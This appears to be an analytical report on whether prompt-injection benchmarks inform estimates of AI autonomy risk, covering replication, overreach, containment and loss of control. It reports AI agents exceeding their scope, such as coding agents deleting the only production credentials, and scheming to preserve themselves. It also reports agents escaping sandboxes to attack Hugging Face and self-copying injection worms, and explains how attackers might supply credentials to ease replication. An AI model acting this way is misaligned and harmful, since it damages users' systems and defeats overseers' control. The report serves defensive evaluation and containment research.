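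This division can leave a product's autonomy untested if the product company builds a more powerful harness than the one the supplier tested. Suppose the supplier found that its model could not keep a server running for more than a day. The product company then adds long-term memory and a second agent that checks the first one's work. The supplier's result may no longer apply, and the product company's injection tests would not show whether it does.

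The two companies can narrow the gap by sharing more than their final scores. Microsoft says it gives companies and teams that build on its models information about performance and responsible use, and suggests tests for the complete system. For autonomy evaluations, a supplier could also describe its test harness, how it counted refusals, and how long the agent ran. The product company could then check whether its assistant has tools or memory that the supplier's test lacked.

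The product company also needs to pass information to the supplier. If the office assistant creates an access key that nobody requested, the company can remove the assistant's permission to create keys, but only the supplier can retrain the model or check whether other customers have seen the same behaviour. When the supplier replaces the hosted model, the product company should repeat its injection tests, even if it has not changed the assistant itself.

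## The case that the two tests answer different questions

A supplier and a product company could save money if one test did the work of both. If resistance to planted emails predicted whether a model could replicate or would exceed its authority, the office assistant's injection score would answer much of the autonomy question. The argument against using it this way has four premises:

1. In an injection test, an outsider supplies the harmful goal. The distinctive worry about autonomy is that a model might pursue one with no outsider involved.
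2. An injection score describes a configured product. A capability score describes a model whose evaluators tried to bring out its full ability.
3. The two scores can vary independently.
4. Forwarding one email reveals little about whether a model could complete a long chain of actions.

### Where the harmful goal comes from

An attacker who plants an email telling the office assistant to forward the budget sheet has chosen the goal, and the tester measures whether the assistant adopts it. This failure would never happen without malicious emails. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had received no such email, so even a perfect filter for outsiders' instructions would not have stopped them.

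However, agents now read messages from other agents, so the "outsider" may be a model. Baek and colleagues list other agents alongside websites and documents as sources of hostile instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes BAD-ACTS, a benchmark in which one compromised agent tries to manipulate others into harmful actions. The manipulation succeeded between 3% and 53% of the time, depending on the model and the setting. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents joined partly because another agent gave them a job.

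Suppose 1,000 agents share a message board, and one of them proposes an attack that nobody asked for. If each of the others has a 20% chance of accepting, about 200 will join. At 1%, about 10 will. Resistance to other agents' messages therefore affects how far a harmful goal spreads, but an injection test does not measure how often an agent proposes one unprompted. A test that uses only strangers' emails may not measure the spread either, because a model that distrusts strangers may still trust a fellow agent.

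The premise has a second weakness: replication tests also supply the goal from outside. The evaluator tells the model to set up a copy of itself, just as the attacker tells the assistant to forward a file. The evaluator is entitled to give the order and the attacker is not, but neither test shows what the model would do if no one gave it the goal. The source of the goal clearly separates injection tests from propensity tests, but separates them much less clearly from capability tests.

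### A product's score and a model's score

The same model can get different injection scores in different software. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test bed of that name and reports that a planted message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's worked on GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. In Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a later version that runs the agent with different software, the same kind of attack worked on GPT-4o in 31.4% of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that existing defences, such as a separate attack detector, could cut the success rate to 8% without any change to the model.

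Other results suggest that the model matters more than the software around it. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which describes a system for attacking agents, reports indirect attack success rates for two models in two harnesses each:

| Model | Its developer's own harness | OpenClaw harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by at most three percentage points, while changing the model within OpenClaw moved the score by almost 47 points. A product company can therefore learn something about a model from a supplier's injection score, even though the company will use a different harness.

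Autonomy results depend on configuration too. Li and colleagues summarise a study of scheming, in which evaluators looked for agents trying to preserve themselves or acquire resources. Removing one tool reduced the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. Capability scores also depend partly on the harness, as in Palisade's replication experiments.

So neither kind of score describes only a model or only a product. The scores still differ in which changes make them out of date. Removing the assistant's mail tool would make its old injection score obsolete, while the supplier's replication result would still apply. But the premise separates the two risks less well than the two scores, because the risk of replication also depends on the assistant's tools and permissions. Without a cloud credential, the assistant could not rent a server, whatever its model can do.

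### Two models with opposite results

Imagine two models that a company could choose for its office assistant:

| Test | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| A planted email asks for the budget sheet | Sends it every time | Never sends it |
| An evaluator asks for a working copy on a new server | Opens an account, then gets lost during the installation | Sets up the copy and keeps it running |

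The strong model is the safer choice for the inbox but the more worrying one for replication. Forwarding a file takes little skill, so a weak model can obey the email. A developer can also train a skilled model to ignore instructions from strangers without removing its ability to install software. In principle, the two tests can therefore rank the same models differently by risk.

Some real models resemble the strong one. About a tenth of DTap's indirect attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, and in Palisade's experiments it installed a working copy of another company's model in 81% of the runs it did not refuse. Nearly 60% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, but it installed a copy in only 33% of the runs it did not refuse. Ranking these two models by injection score would rate the better replicator as safer, though two models cannot establish a trend and Palisade made the break-in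 easy.

No real model is known to resist every planted instruction, and a score near zero can depend on the choice of attack. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports that AgentDojo attacks with a fixed goal succeeded on the first try 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% against Claude Opus 5. Attacks that aimed for an incorrect result close to the user's own task succeeded 13.7% and 3.4% of the time, and with three tries those rates rose to 32.4% and 7.5%.

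The weak model is harder to recognise in published results because most benchmarks count an attack as successful only when the agent finishes the attacker's task. A low score can therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than resistance to the attack. GPT-5.6 Luna's injection results have the same ambiguity.

Several low scores probably reflect, at least in part, limits on what the agent could do rather than resistance to attack. In the original AgentDojo results, which *CorrGRPO* (2026) reprints, attacks on Command-R+ succeeded only 0.95% of the time, but the model could finish just 25% of ordinary tasks. DTap attributes the fairly low score of OpenAI's open-weight OSS-120B to limits on how much text it could handle, which made it miss the planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.2% in *INFUSE* (2026), another injection benchmark, because a spending cap cut its runs short. WASP, which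 tests agents on imitation websites, calls this "security by incompetence" and reports that attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases.

This is a serious problem for the claim that the scores are independent in practice. Even if a model's willingness to follow planted text were unrelated to its skill, its injection and replication scores would both depend partly on skill.

### Whether safety benchmarks rank models alike

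Li and colleagues tested whether different agent-safety benchmarks agree about which models are safest. They compared twelve models on four benchmarks:

- AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent carries out a user's harmful request
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both measure indirect prompt injection
- ODCV-Bench, which measures whether an agent breaks legal, ethical or safety rules to meet a performance target

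None of the four measures replication. Li and colleagues include RepliBench in their catalogue of 40 benchmarks, but they did not run it. ODCV-Bench is the closest to an autonomy test, because the agent can break the rules without any attacker. These are some of the results, with higher percentages meaning less safe behaviour:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
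| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no overall agreement. Four random rankings would have an average W of about 0.25. For the benchmarks' rankings, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so there was no sign of agreement. The researchers consider this consistent with the benchmarks measuring independent aspects of safety.

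The most relevant comparison here, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, found a rank correlation of −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. This would mean that models easier to redirect tended to break fewer rules on their own, but the result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making six comparisons. The correlation between InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench was 0.03, but this figure is barely informative because ten of the twelve models scored zero on InjecAgent and so could not be ranked against each other.

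The AgentDojo scores may also be inverted. Three of the most advanced models supposedly carried out every planted instruction in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent. In DTap, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded about a tenth of the time. Inspect Evals, whose version of AgentDojo Li and colleagues appear to have used, reports an attack success rate of only 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model.

A confusing label could have caused this. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. In the original AgentDojo, the security check is positive when the attacker *meets* the goal, so subtracting it from one would give the share of attacks that failed. Inspect Evals' documentation instead describes security as the agent *avoiding* the attacker's goal, which would make the subtraction correct.

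Li and colleagues defend the 100% scores as genuine, partly because models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's workplaces. But the rankings would be just as similar if every workplace's scores were reversed. Llama 4 Maverick's results are evidence against a reversal, since reversing its AgentDojo score would give 8%, which fits poorly with its 42% on InjecAgent. Reading a few of the runs in which Opus 4.6 supposedly obeyed the attacker would show whether the scores are reversed.

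If the scores are reversed, the correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench becomes +0.53, and the published figures give a W of roughly 0.5. About half of that agreement would come from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the eleven fully tested models on all four benchmarks. The study is therefore only weak evidence that injection robustness and rule-breaking are independent, and it provides no evidence about how injection robustness relates to replication.

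### Injection scores and general ability

More studies compare injection scores with general ability, which is at least related to the ability to replicate. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often failed to finish the attacker's task. Across their ten models, the correlation between ordinary task completion and attack success is about 0.73. *Meta-SecAlign*, a 2025 paper on training models to resist injection, found a similar pattern among three Llama models and reported that the training lowered the attack success rate for all three.

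Later competitions did not show the same relationship. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found some tendency for more capable models to be harder to attack, but with so many exceptions that it calls the correlation minimal to inconsistent. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different attack success rates.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was −0.31 (p = 0.3).

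That result does not establish independence either, because with only 13 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3. But ability is a poor guide to how vulnerable a given model is. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw ability.

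*AgentPerturb* (2026) found something similar for a broader kind of robustness, measured by how far an agent's score falls when researchers disturb its interactions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on a general capability index, but on one benchmark, one model's score fell more than ten times as far as the other's.

The change from a strong positive correlation in 2024 to a weak negative one in 2026 suggests that ability and injection scores have no fixed relationship. The studies used different models and attacks, so the change could have several causes, but defensive training is a likely one. The correlation will be negative if a developer trains its best models hardest against injection, and may be positive if it neglects this training.

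No published study appears to have measured injection robustness and replication in the same set of models. Science questions are a poor substitute for a replication test. The two scores can vary independently, but nobody has established how closely they are related in practice.

### One email and a long chain of actions

In many injection tests, the attacker's task is very short. Inspect Evals gives examples from AgentDojo in which the attacker wants the agent to send a one-line email or delete a particular file. NIST counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. Almost any agent that can use the mail tool could send such an email.

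Short tasks also conceal differences in reliability that matter greatly over a long chain. Suppose one model completes each step correctly 99% of the time and another 90% of the time. If errors are independent and neither model can recover from one, their success rates diverge quickly:

| Length of task | 99% reliable at each step | 90% reliable at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 99% | 90% |
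| 3 steps | 97% | 73% |
| 50 steps | 61% | 0.5% |

The two models would perform fairly similarly if asked to forward an email, but only one would have a reasonable chance of finishing a 50-step installation.

Some injection tests do involve longer tasks. One AgentDojo attack tries to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and then email the user's personal information to an outsider. Debenedetti and colleagues report that this never worked against GPT-4o, whereas attacks in the simulated Slack workplace, such as getting the agent to share a phishing link, succeeded 92% of the time. Li and colleagues describe AgentLAB, a 2026 benchmark with 644 test cases built around long-horizon attacks, which succeeded against GPT-5.1 about 70% of the time on average.

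A long attack does not always require the agent to do a long task, though. In memory poisoning, weeks may pass between the attacker planting a note in the agent's memory and the harm, but the agent may only have to approve one invoice. An attacker who steers an agent through twenty small steps has also done the planning that a model working alone would have to do. To learn about capability from an injection test, an evaluator would need to know how many steps the agent planned and completed without further help.

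Success at a sufficiently demanding injected task would still be strong evidence of autonomous capability. If a planted email told the office assistant to rent a server, install a copy of its model and keep the copy running, and the assistant did so, it would have shown most of the abilities a replication test measures. Failure would be much weaker evidence that the assistant lacks those abilities, because it might have ignored the email or lacked permission to rent the server.

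The fourth premise therefore holds for most current injection tests, but only because of the tasks testers have chosen. Dziemian and colleagues' contest gave the attacker and the agent one turn each. Only 13 of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' catalogue give agents open-ended tools or let them plan autonomously. Baek and colleagues examined 22 red-teaming studies and found that they covered long-horizon threats less than simpler ones.

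### Different questions with possibly related answers

Two tests can measure different things and still have correlated results. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size is not a measure of reading ability. Similarly, even a strong correlation between injection and replication scores would not mean that an email test measures a model's ability to replicate.

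The four premises support treating the measurements as separate. Injection differs from propensity in the source of the goal, and from replication capability mainly in task length. The contrast between products and models is a matter of degree. Together, the premises are enough to show that we cannot conclude from a pass on the email test that the office assistant's model is unable to replicate, or from a failure that it is able to.

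The four premises do not support the stronger conclusion that an injection result should never change anyone's estimate of autonomy risk. That conclusion would require evidence that injection results and autonomy risk are unrelated in practice, and the independence premise has the weakest evidence of the four. It also ignores that the same permissions limit both an assistant redirected by an injection and one that exceeds its authority unprompted.

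## The case that security findings inform autonomy risk estimates

Some researchers already treat security incidents as evidence about loss of control. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists the attack on Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute's July incident as recent cases. Whether they count as loss of control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI could still switch its agents off, so they were not out of control in this sense. Both incidents would count under Ying and colleagues' much broader definition.

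An incident can be informative even if it doesn't meet the strict definition. A security finding could change an estimate of autonomy risk by showing how an agent might start harmful work, how well the limits around it hold, whether it tends to keep to its task, or what it can do.

### From a planted email to a copy nobody controls

A model with no harmful goal of its own could still threaten human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that somebody could instruct it to, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. It is very uncertain how many people have such motives. Someone who does could give the instruction to another person's agent through a planted email, for example.

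Planted instructions can outlast a single conversation and spread beyond it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of Morris-II, a self-copying prompt that Cohen and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. The tests used simulated email assistants and 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. Over a chain of 20 assistants, the prompt copied itself and leaked data almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The leaked data went to other users in the chain, and the attacker had no general way to collect it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes instructions that spread between different companies' agent software without human action, through files the agents keep.

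An outsider can also gain lasting influence over a single agent. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone other than its owner persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat channel it managed. The outsider could edit the document and later added "holidays" on which the agent should behave in particular ways, including one that encouraged it to make other agents shut down.

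In all these cases, text spread or persisted, but no model did. To begin replicating, the office assistant would probably have to install another company's model, as Claude did in Palisade's experiments. Palisade openly instructed its agents to do this, and nobody appears to have shown a hijacked agent completing the whole sequence.

An attacker could make the sequence easier, though, by opening the cloud account in advance and putting the login details in the email. The model would then not need to pass the identity check, which every model in RepliBench failed.

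But a copy that obeys the stranger is still under his control if he can shut down its server. In that case, the company is the victim of a crime committed by a person using the agent. It becomes loss of control in the strict sense only if the copy keeps running after he can no longer stop it, perhaps because it has moved to machines he cannot reach. The evidence therefore supports the claim that an injection can supply a harmful goal, but not the claim that an injection has led to uncontrolled replication.

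### Limits that work whatever the cause

If the assistant's credential does not allow it to create servers, it cannot create one for a stranger or on its own initiative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the three features of an agent's surroundings that matter most for loss of control: its access, its permissions, and how critical the systems it works on are. An agent with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to replicate that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

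Tiffany and colleagues built Sapien on the same principle. Sapien treats any tool call that departs from the user's intent as a rogue action, whether or not an attacker caused it. Before the agent starts work, a separate model writes a policy for the task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the policy. If the employee asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require that the recipient and the amount appear in last week's transactions.

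To test the policies, the researchers assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent, and checked whether each policy permitted any sequence of tool calls that would complete the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. The test doesn't depend on why the agent attempts an action, so the results would be the same for a model that pursued those harmful outcomes on its own. The Toolathlon result is more relevant to replication, which takes many steps.

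The results assume that the agent cannot get around the software that checks its calls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their sandboxes through an unknown flaw, so containment that would hold a weak hijacked model might not hold a skilled one. A vague request also produces a broad policy, so "Cut the cloud bill" might leave the assistant free to delete a server in use.

Some defences protect only against outsiders:

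| Control on the office assistant | Against a planted email | Against an unprompted action |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that removes suspicious emails | Helps | No effect |
| A rule that untrusted text must not influence tool calls | Helps | No effect |
| A credential that cannot create servers | Helps | Helps |
| Limits on outbound connections | Helps | Helps |
| Monitoring of the agent's actions | Helps | Helps |

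A security test that finds a gap in one of the last three controls is direct evidence about autonomy risk. In EchoLeak, the Teams service that fetched any address gave data a way out of the company, regardless of why Copilot put the data in its answer. By contrast, the gap in the XPIA classifier would matter only if somebody sent a malicious message. Of the four possible connections between security findings and autonomy risk, shared containment has the strongest support.

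### One tendency or two

An assistant that forwards the budget sheet to a stranger because of a prompt injection and one that deletes backups unprompted have both done something the employee did not authorise. Both actions might depend on the same disposition to stay within what is authorised. If so, the plentiful results from injection tests would also be evidence about a model's propensity to take unauthorised actions unprompted.

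In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents exceed their scope when no attacker is involved. They ran four products on 500 harmless requests, about 7,500 runs in all. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy up a folder, and three of the four products deleted the only copy of the company's production credentials.

How often a model exceeded its scope varied with the software around it and the wording of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its scope in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. Claude Code never did so when the request stated what it was allowed to do, but did in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. Still, changing the model within one product moved the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points, so models do seem to differ in how well they keep to an unstated limit.

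Qu and colleagues describe prompt injection as a separate problem from the one they study, but this is a choice of scope rather than a measured result. They still list compliance with injected prompts among the types of out-of-scope action seen in deployed agents.

The two tendencies may also have different causes, so an agent could show one without the other. It may obey a planted email because it follows instructions too readily, and overreach because it pursues the user's goal too hard. Developers train models against injection by rewarding them for finishing the user's task despite the planted instructions, which could leave overreach unchanged or strengthen it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were, if anything, too persistent about the tests they had been assigned.

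The benchmark rankings published so far cannot settle the question. To do so, evaluators would have to put the same models in the same harness, with and without an attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) has a suitable design, in which each model faces the same tools, starting state and possible harm under three conditions:

- The model receives an ordinary task, and any harm it causes is a rough measure of spontaneous misbehaviour.
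- The model receives a malicious request.
- The model takes over a run in which another model was already acting on that request, and the only new instruction is "Continue".

The malicious request is made openly, so an evaluator would need to replace it with a planted email to measure robustness to injection. The evaluator could then check whether models that obey the email more often also cause more harm on ordinary tasks. This would take a fair number of models, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level with 12 models, and about 0.36 with 30.

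Even a strong correlation might only mean that some developers train their models more carefully in every respect. A better experiment would be to retrain one model to resist injection and measure whether its unprompted overreach falls. Until someone does this, a low injection rate is not a good reason to lower an estimate of propensity.

### What a success proves and a failure leaves open

If a planted email gets an office assistant to rent a server and install software, the tester knows that this model, in this harness and with these permissions, can carry out those steps. The result does not show how often the assistant would succeed, or that it could complete the steps without any help the email provided, such as a working installation script.

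Success against one system can also be evidence about others. In the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks that had worked on the most robust models worked on other models 44–81% of the time, but those that had worked on vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones.

A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the model may have missed or ignored the instruction, tried and failed, or lacked a suitable tool. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, rules out a missing tool by assuming that the agent has any tool an attack targets. The agent's answer may not reveal the reason for the failure, since *INFUSE* found that explicit refusals were rare in 41,824 attacks on 19 models.

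A successful attack is much stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failed one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a long installation. If it can, a planted email will get it to do so one time in ten, because it usually ignores such emails. If it can't, the attack never works. One success then raises her estimate to 100%, while one failure lowers it only to 47%. Ten independent failures would lower it to 26%, but if the same filter stopped all ten emails, she would learn nothing about the model's ability.

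Testers can also try many wordings of an instruction without learning whether the agent resists attacks with a different aim, as *On Task, Off Track* argues. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports that attacks never succeeded in 5 of its 20 scenarios. Those five included mass deletion of emails and deletion of database rows. The paper suggests that safety training protects better against drastic actions than against forwarding an email. If that held generally, the average success rate of injections would overstate the chance of redirecting an agent toward replication. But the paper cautions that the protection may not extend beyond the conditions it tested.

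The same caution applies to all safety tests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The different kinds of evidence can be combined in a simple formula for one company's assistant:

risk ≈ (H + S) × C × B

- H is the chance in a year that an attacker redirects the assistant toward replication.
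- S is the chance in a year that the assistant starts to replicate unprompted.
- C is capability, the chance that it could complete the task once it tried.
- B is the chance that containment fails to stop it.

The result is the yearly chance that the assistant sets up a copy of some model that keeps running without the company's permission. Nobody knows the true values. For illustration, let H = 0.02, S = 0.001, C = 0.25 and B = 0.1. The risk is then 0.021 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.000525, or about 1 in 1,900.

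| | Starting risk | After cutting H tenfold | After halving B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are the main source (H = 0.02, S = 0.001) | 0.000525 | 0.000075 | 0.0002625 |
| The model is the main source (H = 0.001, S = 0.02) | 0.000525 | 0.0005025 | 0.0002625 |

Cutting H tenfold reduces the total risk sevenfold if attackers are the main source, but by about 4% if the model itself is. Better containment halves the risk in both cases, so a company that doesn't know which source is the main one has a good reason to improve containment first.

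An injection test does not measure H directly, because H also depends on how often somebody tries to start replication this way, which no test of the assistant can measure. Cutting the test's success rate tenfold may not cut H tenfold either, because attackers can try again. If the success rate per email fell from 3.77% to 0.377%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts would fall only from 98% to 31%.

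S is even harder to measure. If the assistant does 5,000 tasks a year, a yearly S of 0.001 would mean one attempt to replicate in five million tasks. A tester would need about 15 million runs without an attempt to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher. Any estimate of S must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as incident records and tests designed to elicit overreach. The value of injection defences depends on S. Cutting H tenfold from 0.02 reduces the risk by a factor of 9.6 if S is 0.0001, but only 2.5 if S is 0.01.

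The formula makes several simplifying assumptions. Adding H and S is accurate only when both are small. Multiplying by C and B assumes that the model's skill and the strength of its containment are unrelated, although a more skilled model is better at getting past restrictions. The formula also uses the same C and B for both routes. In practice, an attacker could raise C by supplying an account or a script, and B could be higher or lower for one route than for the other. For example, a security team may watch closely for stolen credentials but hardly check what its own assistant does with valid ones.

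If B were 0.1 for hijacked agents and 0.5 for unprompted ones, the original risk would be 0.000625:

(0.02 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.5) × 0.25 = 0.000625

Cutting H tenfold would then reduce it 3.6 times instead of seven.

### More autonomy makes each injection worse

Evidence about autonomy is also useful to security teams. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that an agent's failures can cause harm before anyone can intervene, and describes prompt injection as a way to cause such failures deliberately. In the calculation, raising C from 0.25 to 0.75 triples the risk from attackers even if the assistant is no easier to hijack.

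The assistant may also be easier to hijack on longer tasks, because it reads more material that outsiders could have written. Suppose each document independently has a 0.1% chance of containing instructions that the assistant would obey. The chance of a hijacking is about 1% if it reads ten documents for a morning summary, and about 63% if it reads a thousand while moving the shared drive. The employee is also less likely to check each step of a job that takes days.

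*INFUSE* found that greater skill does not automatically compensate for this on long tasks. A product company that replaces its assistant's model should therefore use the supplier's autonomy results to estimate how much a successful injection could accomplish, regardless of the new model's score on injection tests.

### How two expert reports approach loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three conditions for loss of control: AI systems have the capabilities to undermine control, they have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity. These correspond roughly to C, S and B, while H covers the case where someone directs the system. The report finds early signs of these capabilities but concludes that current systems do not pose an immediate risk of loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how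 likely loss of control is in future.

The report was published in February 2026, and some of its evidence is already old. It describes agents as unable to sustain long autonomous work, but by November GPT-6 Astra was reportedly finishing tasks that take a person about a week. The report's more lasting point is that a loss of control would require several capabilities to work together, in sequence and in real environments, while most experiments test them separately.

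*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls loss-of-control assessment "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It recommends studying both capabilities and propensities, and suggests tracking precursors such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. It describes existing results as early evidence about individual components. These results do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

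The Consensus also describes the possibility that people deliberately release highly autonomous agents, which the formula leaves out. It reports that some agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. No attacker has hijacked such an agent, and it has not exceeded its instructions, so neither H nor S would include it.

Neither document uses injection success rates to assess loss of control. The Consensus places prompt injection under "AI agents in the economy", which is separate from its policy area on loss of control. But it lists the environment and the scaffold among the conditions that determine whether control-undermining capabilities emerge, and security testers routinely examine both.

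### What a security report would have to record

Most injection reports give a single success rate, which combines several of the quantities in the formula. Suppose testers send the office assistant 1,000 emails telling it to set up a model on an outside server, with these invented results:

| What happened | Emails |
|---|---|
| The email never reached the model | 600 |
| The model ignored the instruction | 340 |
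| The model tried but failed during the installation | 40 |
| The model finished the installation, but a network rule stopped the copy from running | 15 |
| The copy ran | 5 |

The overall success rate is 0.5%, but the breakdown is much more informative. The model tried to obey 60 of the 400 emails it received (15%). It had the skill to finish 20 of those 60 attempts (33%), and containment failed in 5 of those 20 (25%). An evaluator could use the 33% as a first estimate of C and the 25% as a first estimate of B. If a filter had stopped 995 emails and the other five had all succeeded, the overall rate would be the same, but the model and its containment would look far more worrying.

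For an autonomy estimate, a report would need to include at least the following:

| Needed for | What to record |
|---|---|
| H | What the attacker controlled and knew, how many attempts there were, and how many reached the model |
| S | What the agent did on the same tasks with no planted text, and in how many runs a forbidden action was available |
| C | How many steps the agent planned and completed, what help the attacker gave, and where failed attempts stopped |
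| B | Which actions the system blocked, which it allowed, and how long people took to notice and respond |
| All four | The model version, harness, permissions, exact instructions and limits on time or spending |

The logs have to cover every way the agent can act. Qu and colleagues recorded both the commands their coding agents ran and the products' internal events, because some tools can read or edit a file without running a command. The exact instructions also matter, because one statement about scope changed Claude Code's rate from 17.1% to zero.

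The record should also include blocked attempts, because the assistant's unprompted request for a server is evidence about S even if the cloud provider refuses it.
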